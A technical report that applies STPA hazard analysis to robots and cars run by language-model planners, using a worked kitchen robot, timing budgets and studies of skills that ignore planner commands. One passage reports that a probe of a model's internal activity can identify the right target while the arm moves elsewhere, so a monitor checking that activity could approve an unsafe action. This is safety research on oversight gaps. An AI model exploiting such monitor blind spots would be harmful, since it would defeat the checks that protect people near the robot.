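Twelve skills and four types of unsafe control action give 48 combinations, regardless of how many different sentences people use to instruct the robot. Adding ten true-or-false conditions raises the total to 49,152. Analysts don't write all of these out, because most conditions are irrelevant to most commands, but someone still has to choose which ten conditions to include.

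*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in ordinary language and runs in the CARLA driving simulator. The analysis starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and identifies nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each, it considers what a dangerous instruction could cause. The list is short because a car can do only a limited number of things.

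They used the results to build part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its core is two reusable patterns of argument, one for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for showing that it accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues say that earlier safety cases for self-driving cars, including one based on STPA, are unsuitable because they leave out hazards that arise from a passenger's instructions. STPA can cover these hazards if the analyst includes the passenger as a controller in the diagram.

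Yu and colleagues added "safe events" to HARA to record what should happen when the car accepts and follows a safe instruction, but they don't rate the risk of these events. A wrongly refused instruction therefore gets no severity rating, even if the passenger asked the car to pull over because it was filling with smoke. STPA would treat the refusal as a command not provided. Yu and colleagues also conclude that instructions need explicit labels as safe or dangerous, while noting that safety depends heavily on context. A label on "reverse" alone would often be wrong, so the label has to cover both the instruction and what is behind the car.

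The study includes no new experiments, and the evidence in its safety case comes from existing documents about SimLingo. The claims apply only to driving in the simulator.

STPA's answer is more limited for a household robot. An analyst can write "Planner provides *pour* when the liquid would react dangerously with the contents of the container", and this covers every pair of chemicals. But the robot can obey the resulting constraint only if the planner's process model includes what is in both bottles and how they react. The general wording keeps the list of UCAs short, but the process model still has to cover an open-ended set of chemical combinations.

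Some planners have no fixed list of commands, because they write new programs for the robot or pass free-form sentences to a vision-language-action model. An analyst can then analyze the motion controller instead, which has a fixed set of commands for speed and force. A limit on force is easy to state at that level, but the controller has no information about whether a cup contains soup or bleach.

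Gao and colleagues note that STPA can't guarantee a complete model of the system. Doshi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only agents with a single, narrow task, because they think precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents are too hard to write. ARGOS has the same limitation, since its rule base is a finite list and the analysis includes no physical properties for an object without a close match there. SafeGate is more cautious because it does not proceed when a hazard it has identified matches no template. Language models could also suggest contexts to an STPA analyst, if their suggestions prove reliable.

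### What can change once the robot is moving

The four main studies differ on whether events during a task can correct the plan or the hazard analysis. This matters because a hazard analysis of free-text commands is bound to be incomplete.

| Work | Can execution change the plan? | Can execution change the analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | Yes. Each tool's result goes back to the model, and the user can refuse to confirm a call | No. Labels on data can change while the agent runs, but the losses and rules stay fixed |
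| Obi and colleagues | Only by ending it. A violation halts the robot for good | No. Users can add hazard templates, but only when the screening finds a gap before the task |
| Chen and colleagues | No. ARGOS writes requirements and does not control the robot | No. It works from text, the rule base and a fixed robot specification |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes, in that SimLingo responds to new camera images as it drives | No. The procedure for building the safety case has no step for revising it after a drive |

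SafeGate comes closest to closing the feedback loop. When it halts the robot, it records the time, the action and the condition that the robot violated. A planner could use this record to choose a different step, and a safety engineer could use it to write a new template, but SafeGate doesn't send it to either of them during the task. Obi and colleagues made the halt permanent so that the planner can't override it. This sensibly guards against a planner that would repeat the same step, but it can leave the robot standing over a child while holding a pan of hot soup.

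A fixed set of recovery movements would be a compromise. Chen and colleagues use a robot specification that includes such a set. The robot stores its last ten seconds of movement and can reverse out of a collision or a spot where it is stuck without a new decision by the planner. Reversing might move the pan away from the child, but the planner's process model would still show the robot in its old position unless something reported the retreat.

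## A worked STPA of a kitchen robot with a planner and skills

A small kitchen task is enough to work out which reports a planner needs from its skills. The example was invented for this report, and its timings are illustrative except where they come from a named experiment.

The robot has one arm on a wheeled base. A person says "heat the soup and serve it" and sits down at a table in the next room. A pan of soup is on a gas hob, with a bowl on the counter beside it. The planner, a vision-language model, produces a plan: light the burner, wait five minutes, turn the burner off, lift the pan, pour the soup, set the pan down on the hob and serve the bowl.

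### Hazards and control structure

The losses are an injury (L-1), a fire or other damage to the home (L-2), and a person who doesn't get the meal (L-3).

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: a burner is lit and no person or controller is monitoring it | L-1, L-2 | Somebody or something must monitor every lit burner |
| H-2: hot soup or a hot pan has no secure support | L-1, L-2 | Hot things must rest on a stable surface or in a firm, level grip |
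| H-3: the robot is moving something hot towards a person and can't stop in time | L-1 | The robot must always be able to stop short of a person |
| H-4: the robot is stuck partway through the task | L-3 | The robot must be able to finish the task or hand it back |

H-1 is a familiar danger even in kitchens without robots. Unattended cooking is the leading contributing factor in US home cooking fires and in the deaths they cause, according to figures in Security Sales & Integration's *NFPA* (2025).

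The control structure has the usual five levels. The table lists every command and every report in the baseline design, before any improvements.

| Level | Commands it sends down | Reports it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Person | *Instruction* and *Cancel* to the planner; *Emergency stop* straight to the motion controller | "Finished" or "cannot do this" |
| Planner | *Light burner*, *Turn burner off*, *Lift pan*, *Fetch bowl*, *Pour soup*, *Set pan down*, *Serve bowl*, *Stop* | "Done" or "failed", with one head-camera image, when a skill ends |
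| Skills | Movements of the arm and base; opening and closing of the gripper | Camera images, joint and wheel positions, gripper width, force at the wrist |
| Motion controller | Motor currents and braking | Motor positions and currents, distance to nearby objects |
| Kitchen: hob, pan, soup, bowl and people | (nothing lies below) | (nothing lies below) |

The drawing already shows two weaknesses. *Emergency stop* skips two levels, which STPA allows and which makes it fast, but there is no arrow to the planner reporting that somebody has pressed the button. The second weakness is the label "done". Leveson and Thomas advise against labels as vague as "Status" and recommend labeling each arrow with the information it carries. On this robot, a skill sends "done" when its allotted time runs out, so an accurate label would be "time expired".

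### Ten unsafe control actions

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Not provided | Planner does not provide *Turn burner off* when the burner is lit and the robot has left for the table [H-1] |
| UCA-2 | Not provided | Planner does not provide *Set pan down* when the robot is holding a hot pan and can't pour [H-2, H-4] |
| UCA-3 | Provided | Planner provides *Fetch bowl* while the gripper is holding a hot pan [H-2] |
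| UCA-4 | Provided | Planner provides *Set pan down* when the chosen burner is lit and the robot is about to leave [H-1] |
| UCA-5 | Provided | Person provides *Cancel* when the burner is lit and nobody is in the kitchen [H-1] |
| UCA-6 | Provided | Motion controller provides full braking while the robot is carrying an open bowl of hot soup near a person [H-2] |
| UCA-7 | Too early | Planner provides *Pour soup* before a bowl is in place [H-2] |
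| UCA-8 | Too late | Planner provides *Stop* more than half a second after a person steps into the path of the hot pan [H-3] |
| UCA-9 | Stopped too soon | *Set pan down* skill stops the lowering movement before the pan rests on the hob [H-2] |
| UCA-10 | Lasts too long | *Pour soup* skill keeps tilting the pan after the bowl is full [H-2] |

*Light burner* and *Turn burner off* are momentary commands, so a burner that stays on too long counts as a missing or late *Turn burner off* rather than as the fourth type.

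UCA-5 is an unsafe control action by the person. Somebody who says "never mind the soup" could reasonably expect the robot to leave the kitchen safe, but on this robot *Cancel* ends the current skill and deletes the rest of the plan, including the step that would have turned off the gas.

### Why the burner stays lit

Suppose the planner orders *Turn burner off* at the right time. The skill grips the knob, but the knob is greasy and the fingers slip. The skill tries again, then times out after eight seconds and sends "done". The planner's process model now shows the burner as off, because the planner ordered that and the skill reported success. The robot pours the soup, puts the pan back on the same burner and drives to the table with the bowl. The gas is still burning, and the planner doesn't order the burner off again (UCA-1).

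No part of the robot has broken. Leveson and Thomas describe the general flaw as a control algorithm that assumes earlier commands worked. They consider it especially relevant when no feedback shows whether a command succeeded. Their example is an aircraft brake controller that doesn't brake because it wrongly assumes an earlier brake command took effect.

Ending a skill on a timer is ordinary engineering practice. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for returning control to a planner: a fixed timer, a detector that judges whether the step has succeeded, and the planner's own forecast of how long the step will take. The detector did consistently well and the forecast did worst. For robots that use a timer, the paper recommends 4 to 8 seconds. The soup robot wrongly records an expired timer as success. The paper's control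 loop doesn't have to do this, because its planner looks at the scene again after every handover.

A learned judgment about when a skill has ended can cause the same error. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), an evaluator predicts that a skill has ended, and the agent records the step as complete and moves on. The record persists into the next skill, as a mistaken one would. *ReViP* (2026) uses the term "false completion" for a policy that behaves as if it had finished while the camera images show that it hasn't. The policies there don't report completion, so the researchers infer it when the robot's actions stop changing much. By that test, a robot could count as finished while its hand is only resting on a greasy knob.

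Thomas's search for causes that don't involve a failure works here as it did for the lander. An expired timer triggered "done", so the engineers look for anything that could use up eight seconds while the burner is lit. The knob may be greasy, or it may turn only when pushed in. The pan's handle may be in the way, or the skill may have waited for a person to move aside.

The slipping fingers are a class 4 cause, since the skill received the order and the burner stayed on. The misleading "done" is a class 2 cause, since the planner doesn't get the true state. A grippier hand would solve only the greasy knob problem, while an accurate report would let the planner respond to all four problems. A class 1 cause is also possible. When the robot lifts the pan, the next image may show a small blue flame. If the planner gives more weight to its own record than to the image, it goes on to the next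 step despite the correct input.

Better planning alone doesn't solve this, because the planner did remember to turn off the gas. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested planners in a simulated household with 388 safety risks. For about three-quarters of these risks, the precaution comes after the risky step, such as turning off a stove after use. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, the highest-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took 90.5% of the precautions due after a risky step but only 30.3% of those due before one. Newer models may well do better on both.

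Lu and colleagues suggest that a planner can handle the later precautions by reasoning from the written history of its actions. The soup robot's history contains the entry "Turn burner off: done", so its planner would wrongly conclude that the burner is off. The benchmark's formal model also assigns each action a fixed result, so a planner passes if it orders the stove off at the right time. The benchmark doesn't test cases where that order has no effect.

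### The pan in the gripper

UCA-3 begins when somebody takes the bowl from the counter while the soup is heating. The robot lifts the pan, and the *Pour soup* skill finds nothing to pour into and sends "failed". The planner receives an image of an empty counter and orders *Fetch bowl*. Every demonstration used to train that skill began with an empty hand, so its first movement is to open the gripper, which drops the pan.

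If the image showed the pan in the gripper, the cause is in class 1, because the planner had the information and treated the missing bowl as the only problem. If the pan was outside the image, the cause is in class 2, because "failed" doesn't indicate what the robot is holding. In class 3, the planner need not make a bad decision at that moment, since an earlier *Fetch bowl* order could have waited in a queue and reached the skill after the robot lifted the pan. In class 4, the gripper opens without any order, perhaps because it loses power.

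*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* partly defends against stale orders by having the agent discard the movement waiting to run when the evaluator predicts the end of a skill. For UCA-9 this could do harm, because the discarded movement might be the last three centimetres of lowering the pan.

The *Set pan down* skill could stop early for several reasons. It may run out of time because it began with a long detour around a kettle. The force at the wrist may drop because the pan has touched the rim of another pot, and the skill may treat this as contact with the hob. A person may press *Emergency stop*. In each case the robot ends up with a hot pan in the air or half supported, and whether anybody gets hurt depends on the next command, since *Serve bowl*, for example, would begin by letting go of the pan.

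*ReinforceGen* (2025) distinguishes two errors in predicting when a skill has ended. Missing a real ending had little effect on performance in that work, but predicting an ending too early could leave the robot unable to recover. For the soup robot, a missed ending means a delay of a few seconds and perhaps a cooler meal. Hu and colleagues found that a success detector still helps when it makes a moderate number of errors, but they measured how often the robot completed its tasks. A detector could do well by that measure and still be too unreliable for tasks that involve the gas.

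### Five reports the planner needs

Leveson and Thomas's procedure for finding missing feedback identifies five reports that the soup robot's planner needs but the baseline doesn't supply. The requirements cover what this robot needs, even if current robots don't provide it.

| Report | Content | Timing | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of completion | The measured state that the step was meant to produce, with the time and source of the measurement, or "not confirmed" | Within 10 seconds of the skill's end, and before the robot leaves the hob | The planner marks the step complete only on positive evidence; otherwise it checks again, repeats the step or calls the person |
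| State left after an abort | What the gripper is holding, what supports it, whether it is hot, and how long the robot can hold still | Within 0.5 seconds of the stop | Until the pan is secure, the planner may order only *Set pan down* or *Stop* |
| Effects that continue after a step | What is still happening, where, since when, and the latest safe time to end it | When the effect starts, every 10 seconds, and at every change | The planner keeps the entry open until a measurement closes it, and does not finish or cancel the task before then |
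| Refusal or alteration of a command | Which command, the reason, and what the skill is doing instead | Within 0.5 seconds, and before any substitute movement | The planner does not repeat the command unchanged; it replans from the reported state |
| Warning that interrupts the plan | What the danger is, where it is, and how much time remains | Within 0.05 seconds of detection, without waiting for the skill to end | The planner suspends the plan and resumes only when a new measurement shows that the danger has passed |

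**Evidence of completion** has to come from the kitchen, not from the skill's record of its movements. A sensor on the gas supply to each burner would be enough. A camera could also help if the question asked about its image is well worded. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check completion by asking about the state of the world. It is easier to judge from one picture whether a can is in the bin than whether the robot put it there. For the soup robot, the question would be whether the flame is out.

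That system checks the result only before the robot drives somewhere else. This would be a sensible time to check the burner, because correcting it later means driving back. But the check covers only what its criterion mentions, and a criterion such as "the bowl is in the gripper" would be met even with the gas on. A check at the end also misses earlier hazards, such as a pan that hung over the edge of the hob a minute before.

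The 10-second limit is long enough for a slow check. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) verifies a finished step from two images and the instruction in under 10 seconds.

A progress signal is faster but weaker evidence. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a skill sends the planner an estimate of its progress twice a second, and the estimate levels off when the hand misses its grasp. On the soup robot, a signal like this could reveal the slipping fingers before the eight seconds are up. Its training target, however, comes from the clock:

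p = (t − 1) / (T − 1)

Here t is the number of the current frame and T is the number of frames in the recorded step. The skill learns to estimate how far along a typical recording it is. The paper describes this estimate as a proxy for completion, not a calibrated measure, so a value of 1 would not be evidence that the gas is off.

The report on the **state left after an abort** addresses UCA-2, UCA-3 and UCA-9. The planner needs the state of the pan, but "failed" and "stopped" describe only the skill. Holding still has a time limit because the arm may overheat or the grip may weaken. If a person pressed *Emergency stop*, the motion controller has to send the report because the skill may no longer be running. The planner's order to set the pan down must then wait until the person releases the stop.

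**Effects that continue after a step** need a separate list from completed steps. The effect of *Light burner* can last for hours after the step is complete. On the soup robot, lighting the burner opens an entry, and only a gas reading of zero closes it. *Cancel* deletes the remaining steps but keeps the open entries, which removes the danger in UCA-5. An open entry for a burner also stops the planner from putting the pan back on that burner, which prevents UCA-4.

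If the gas reports stop arriving, the entry must change to "unknown", and the planner has to treat the burner as lit. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that substitute a default value for missing feedback. The entry also has to follow the measurement when nobody has given the robot an order, because a person may relight the burner to make tea. *IS-Bench* doesn't cover this case, since only the planner's own actions change its kitchen. Other effects also last. The pan stays hot after the flame is out, and soup on the floor stays slippery.

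A skill needs to report any **refusal or alteration** of a command to the planner, even when the skill has acted sensibly. If the hob is full and the skill puts the pan on the wooden counter instead, a planner without that report may later send the robot to the wrong place for the pan, or leave the counter to scorch. A skill can't report that it ignored a command if it didn't detect this, so evidence of completion has to reveal that case.

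The baseline planner receives nothing until a skill ends, so warnings need a new route to reach it while a skill is running. The software around the planner must also be able to cancel a reply in progress. Otherwise, a warning that arrives on time could wait several seconds while the model finishes writing an obsolete plan.

### Whether the planner has enough time

A report helps only if the robot can still do something about it. The condition is

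T_sense + T_report + T_plan + T_act < T_harm

T_harm is the time from the start of the dangerous state to the injury or damage. T_sense is the time until a measurement reveals the danger, including any wait for the next check. T_report is the time the message takes to reach the planner, T_plan is the time the planner takes to choose a response, and T_act is the time until the response has removed the danger. An engineer should use slow-case values for the four delays and a fast-case value for T_harm, because a response that is fast enough on average can still come too late in some cases.

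A fire experiment gives a rough value of T_harm for the burner. Hamins, Kim and Bundy (2018), in *Investigation of Residential Cooktop Ignition Prevention Technologies*, heated 50 grams of canola oil, a layer about 3 millimetres deep, on hobs at full power. On a gas hob, the oil caught fire about 420 seconds into one test. In an electric test from the same series, recording began a minute before the power came on, so 360 seconds is a safer figure in case the gas test did the same. Leftover soup would take longer because the water has to boil away first, but STPA assumes worst-case conditions, and the next pan on that burner could contain oil.

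The table applies the condition to the lit burner (UCA-1) and to a person who steps into the path of the hot pan (UCA-8).

| Delay | Burner lit, robot at the table | Person steps into the pan's path |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 s | 0.10 s |
| Reporting | 1 s | 0.05 s |
| Planning | 58 s | 1.26 s |
| Acting | 60 s | 0.20 s |
| **Total** | **129 s** | **1.61 s** |
| Time to harm | 360 s | 0.50 s |
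| Result | Holds, with 231 s to spare | Fails by 1.11 s |

The planning time assumed for the burner is deliberately long. *HiMe* (2026) measured planner calls to GPT-4o over a remote connection and found a median of 38.6 seconds, with 99% finished within 57.3 seconds. Models running locally had medians of 6 to 7 seconds. Even with the slow connection, the robot has time to put down the bowl, drive back and turn the knob.

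It also has time for a second attempt. If the fingers slip again and every delay repeats, the second attempt ends after 258 seconds. A third would end after 387 seconds, which is too late. The planner should therefore call the person after the first failed attempt, while somebody still has time to walk to the kitchen.

All of this depends on the gas sensor. Without it, the robot might not look at the hob again until it brings back the empty bowl 20 minutes later. T_sense would then be 1,200 seconds, and no planner could be fast enough.

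A language-model planner can take too long to protect a person in the pan's path. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long language models took to deal with an operator's command to a humanoid robot. Without limits on how much context the models used, the three cloud models had medians of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds, and a small local model had a median of 1.26 seconds. The paper describes even the fastest as ten times too slow for a test that allowed 500 milliseconds. That overstates the gap, since 1.26 seconds is about two and a half times the limit. The paper concludes that fixed monitors on board the robot should enforce time-critical rules and the language model should handle decisions that can take as long as a turn in a conversation, and this division also suits the kitchen robot.

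*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a robot correctly decided to stop but did so too late. The robot was watering a plant and began to spill water onto a radio. A fast model detected the danger at 2.33 seconds, 0.27 seconds before the water hit the radio. Other delays in the system added 1.56 seconds, so the robot stopped at 3.89 seconds. A slower model in the same system took 7.11 seconds and wrongly classified the action as safe. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have saved the radio unless it had raised the alarm more than a second earlier than the fast model did.

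Planners are getting faster. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) cut the time for a plan on a real robot from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds. At that speed, the total for the person in the pan's path would be 0.475 seconds, 25 milliseconds under the limit. That margin is too thin to rely on, and the paper's planner produces short movement targets rather than reconsidering a household task.

### What a local reflex can and can't do

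A local reflex is a fixed response that runs in the motion controller or in an appliance without involving the planner, so T_report and T_plan drop out of the condition. For the person in the pan's path, sensing and acting take 0.30 seconds, which leaves 0.20 seconds to spare.

| Situation | Time to harm | What a reflex can detect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pan starts to slip from the gripper | 0.3 s | The change in force at the fingers | Reflex tightens the grip |
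| A person steps into the pan's path | 0.5 s | The distance to the person | Reflex stops the arm; the planner later decides how to continue |
| *Fetch bowl* arrives while the robot holds the pan | 1 s | The weight in the gripper, but not whether it is hot | Reflex keeps the gripper closed; the planner finds a place for the pan |
| The pan hangs over the hob after an abort | 30 s | The weight still on the wrist, but not where the pan could safely go | Reflex holds the pan level; the planner orders *Set pan down* |
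| The burner is lit and the robot is at the table | 360 s | Nothing, from sensors in the arm | The planner sends the robot back, or the hob cuts off the gas |

The first two dangers need a reflex because the planner is too slow. The lit burner needs the planner, or a device in the hob, because a robot at the table can't feel whether the gas is on. A pan hanging over the hob needs both a reflex to keep it level and the planner to choose a clear burner.

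A reflex that is fast enough can still cause a different hazard. The 0.20 seconds for stopping assumes hard braking, which spills the soup (UCA-6), as in the ARGOS example. A gentle stop takes 0.50 seconds, so the condition fails again. At half the speed, an equally gentle stop takes 0.25 seconds and the condition holds.

The robot therefore has to slow down before anybody appears, but the motion controller can't distinguish hot soup from an equal weight of cold water. The planner has to describe the load when it sends the command, for example as "carrying hot liquid, uncovered". The reflex can then act without the planner in an emergency, but only because the planner supplied the right context beforehand. If the planner's process model wrongly shows the bowl as empty, the robot drives at full speed and the reflex can't prevent both a spill and a collision.

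A reflex in the hob can also measure the wrong temperature. In the gas-hob test in which the oil caught fire at about 420 seconds, the hob's automatic cut-off shut off the gas at 840 seconds, after all the oil had burned away. The cut-off worked as designed, but its switch was under the body of the hob, about 5 centimetres from the centre of the burner, where the temperature lagged far behind the pan's. The switch reacted when its surroundings reached roughly 190 °C, and the pan was at about 400 °C when the oil ignited.

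Hamins and colleagues tested two other gas hobs whose sensors pressed against the bottom of the pan on a spring. These turned the flame down before the oil could ignite in any of the four standard pans. On the two hobs with the hidden switch, the oil caught fire in all four. In one of these fires, the oil burned for more than three minutes after the gas was off, so a robot that arrived late and turned the knob correctly would still have faced a burning pan. A company that sells the robot doesn't choose the customer's hob and can't assume it has the better sensor, so the robot needs its own measurement of whether the burner is lit.

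## Experiments on skills that ignore the planner's commands

The five reports that the soup robot's planner needs all travel upwards and help it choose the right command, but the command must then change what the arm does. A skill can receive a correct command, move smoothly and finish a sensible task even though the command barely affects its movement. As with the arm that kept moving after "stop", the cause is in class 4 for the planner's loop and in class 1 for the skill's own loop.

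Logs of ordinary work rarely show whether a skill is ignoring the planner's commands. When the planner commands the obvious next step and the robot does it, the skill may have followed the command or picked the same step from the camera images. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the command and keep everything else the same.

### Erasing the planner's endpoint

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, which also provided the fast planning time in the kitchen example, describes such a test. The planner is a vision-language model that receives the camera images and the instruction and outputs up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper is open or closed, and the number of control steps for the arm to get there, which take about a second at most on the real robot. The executor is a smaller network that turns each waypoint into movements.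 It also receives the images and the instruction directly.

The executor starts from random noise and refines it into a movement, so the same inputs produce slightly different movements each time. The researchers used this variation as a yardstick:

S = (median change in movement when the waypoint changes) / (median change when only the noise changes)

They then replaced the waypoint's target position with the arm's position at the start of the segment, which in effect commanded the arm to stay where it was. The images, instruction and noise stayed the same. This changed the movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. By comparison, swapping the main camera image changed it 281% as much as new noise, swapping the instruction 158%, and adding four steps to the waypoint's duration 19%. The executor responded to the images, the instruction and the waypoint's duration, but hardly at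 all to its target position.

The researchers also erased every endpoint during whole tasks on LIBERO-Long, which contains the longest tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. The success rate stayed at 91.0%.

The first attempted fix fed the distance from the current position to the target into every layer of the executor. In training, that distance is almost exactly the sum of the movements the executor must predict, so the executor learned to copy it and largely stopped using the images. The final version feeds in the target only during the early, coarse part of the refinement. During training, it also blurs the target and sometimes leaves it out.

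| Version | Effect of erasing the endpoint (S) | Response to a new camera image, compared with the standard version | Success with the plan intact | Success with endpoints erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| First repair | 348% | 27% | 15% | about 1% |
| Final repair | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The 7.4-point drop in the last row shows that the executor now uses the endpoint. The more important result for a safety engineer is that the repaired robot still finished the task in 88.8% of episodes when the plan in effect commanded no arm movement. The plan still contained gripper commands and durations, so it was not equivalent to a stop command, but the executor could usually finish the task in these episodes without the planner's targets.

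Planning time fell to 125 milliseconds because the planner wrote a whole waypoint at a time instead of one number at a time. This was a separate change, and by itself it did not make the executor more likely to follow the plan.

The researchers built the standard version for this experiment by adapting Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA, so the 0.6% doesn't show how common the fault is in other robots. They trained each version only once and ran the erasure test only in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, the slow planner succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, the fast one in 46, and the fast one with the repaired executor in 51. These differences are too small to rank the three.

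### Why the task still succeeds

The executor didn't need the endpoint because the images and the instruction usually revealed the task. Often the images alone are enough to identify it. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without instructions. On LIBERO-Long it succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the same kind of policy with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with instructions.

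They explain the difference with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action a depends on the instruction ℓ once the image v is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If every demonstration with a bottle in view shows the robot picking it up, the right side is close to zero, and the policy can fit the training data about as well without using the instruction.

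In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the command after such training while keeping each scene fixed. They asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, such as the barbecue sauce instead of the tomato sauce. In simulation, four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On a real robot, two of them did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

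In the two models tested, a simple classifier could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, yet the arm moved elsewhere. A monitor that checked that activity for the right target could therefore approve a movement towards the wrong one.

The familiar object seems to be part of the cause. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed it from some scenes, and average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. They also tried a remedy that computes the movement with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. Across their whole benchmark, this raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% at best.

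### When only the planner has the reason

A skill that ignores the planner does little harm when the right action is clear from the images, but it becomes dangerous when the reason for a command is not in them. Suppose the person tells the soup robot that the left burner leaks gas, and the planner orders the skill to set the pan down on the right burner. Both burners are free and look the same, and in every demonstration the pan went on the left one, so the skill puts it there. The soup still gets served, so a test that counts served soup records a success.

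Such conflicts may be rare, which would make an average even less informative. If one command in a thousand contradicts what the scene suggests, a skill that ignores those commands but gets everything else right still scores 99.9%.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, propose that a plan affects behavior only when it carries information the executor can't get from its other inputs. They measure the overlap as

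R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

Here y is the choice to be made, c is what the executor already receives, H is the remaining uncertainty about the choice, and m is the number of options. R ranges from 0, where c gives no information about y, to 1, where c fully determines y.

To test the idea, they used generic instructions that didn't name the target. They then replaced the training demonstrations with pairs in which the same scene led to different choices, such as placing either of two bowls. This lowered R from 0.47 to 0. The effect of giving opposite plans, on a scale where 1 means the robot always obeys, rose from 0.19 to 0.65. They kept the executor and the training method the same in both cases.

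For the soup robot, this suggests recording demonstrations that use each burner in otherwise identical kitchens. An analyst who includes the developer in the control structure, as DeepSTPA does, could write the lack of such demonstrations as an unsafe control action: "Developer provides demonstrations with only one choice per scene when the planner will need to command another."

In another simulated test, Cercola and colleagues hid the target object partway through a task. A robot that kept its earlier plan did up to 36 percentage points better than the unmodified model. This is close to the kitchen problem, because a planner's memory is most useful when the camera view has become worse. In the test with the bowls, however, adding the plan lowered the rate of successful grasps by about 27 points. None of the four effect sizes matched what the researchers had predicted in advance.

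### A driving model that detects an obstacle and hits it

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), much the same team, looked for cases of this fault in which the model fails to brake. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. One network does both, so the written reasoning is the closest thing it has to a planner's command.

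A car can hit an obstacle because its network didn't detect the obstacle, can't produce a suitable braking path, or detected the obstacle but hardly changed the path. Each cause needs a different fix. To tell these causes apart, the researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network register the obstacle? | Train a simple classifier on its internal activity | Almost perfect separation of scenes with and without the obstacle (0.998, where 0.5 is chance) |
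| Does the obstacle change the path enough? | Check whether the planned path overlaps the obstacle | 58.1% of paths still ran into it |
| Can the network produce a safe path? | Supply the obstacle's exact position while the path forms | Overlap fell to 14.5% |

All of the remaining 14.5% came from scenes with the obstacle 8 metres ahead, where some vehicles left no room to stop. So about 44 of the original 58 percentage points were avoidable. At 8 metres, on most paths the car slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

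The planned path depended mainly on the car's own recent speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Still, a safety driver who read "stop" on a display would have little reason to trust that the car was about to stop.

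The fault persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 simulated runs, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model slowed by about 2 metres a second on average and hit the stopped car in 13 of the runs.

The proposed remedy leaves the network's weights alone. The path forms in small steps, and at each step the software adds a push away from any path that goes past a safe stopping point:

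x_next = x + Δt × v(x) − η × ∇E(x)

Here x is the unfinished path, v is the network's own correction, Δt is the step size, E is a penalty for driving too far, and η sets the strength of the guidance. None of the 24 runs with this guidance ended in a collision, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 12%. The guidance added 3.8 milliseconds of computation. The model's ordinary replanning took 2.3 seconds, which could by itself break the timing condition from the kitchen example.

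In those runs, the researchers supplied the stopped car's exact position and kept the guidance switched on throughout. A real car would have to work out where and whether to stop. Using signals from inside the network for this worked fairly well at new sites in the first simulator, cutting overlap from 65.0% to 11.7%. In a second simulator, the signals did not reliably distinguish a stopped car blocking the lane from a car driving normally ahead, even after the researchers refitted them, so guidance based on them could make the car brake hard in ordinary traffic.

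Recorded driving is poorly suited to finding this fault because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues selected 273 recorded moments with a stationary object near the car's path, usually another car parked at the curb. None required braking, and only 2.5% of planned paths overlapped the object.

### Skills that accept more kinds of command

A skill may also fail to follow the planner because the planner's commands can't express the intended behavior. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that confused a mushroom with a hammer. The planner detected the mistake but could only send subtasks such as "reach for the hammer", and the robot repeated the error.

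The steerable policies accept six styles of command: a whole task, a subtask, a single movement such as "move left", a path for the gripper across the image, a point in the image, and combinations of these. Other models relabeled an existing robot dataset to produce nearly 2 million such commands, up from 38,000 task labels. The skill receives only the current command and the image, so it can't fall back on the overall instruction as the executor in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* could. When a person chose the commands, at most one every two seconds, the robot completed almost all the test tasks. A language-model planner that could use all six styles did better than one restricted to subtasks.

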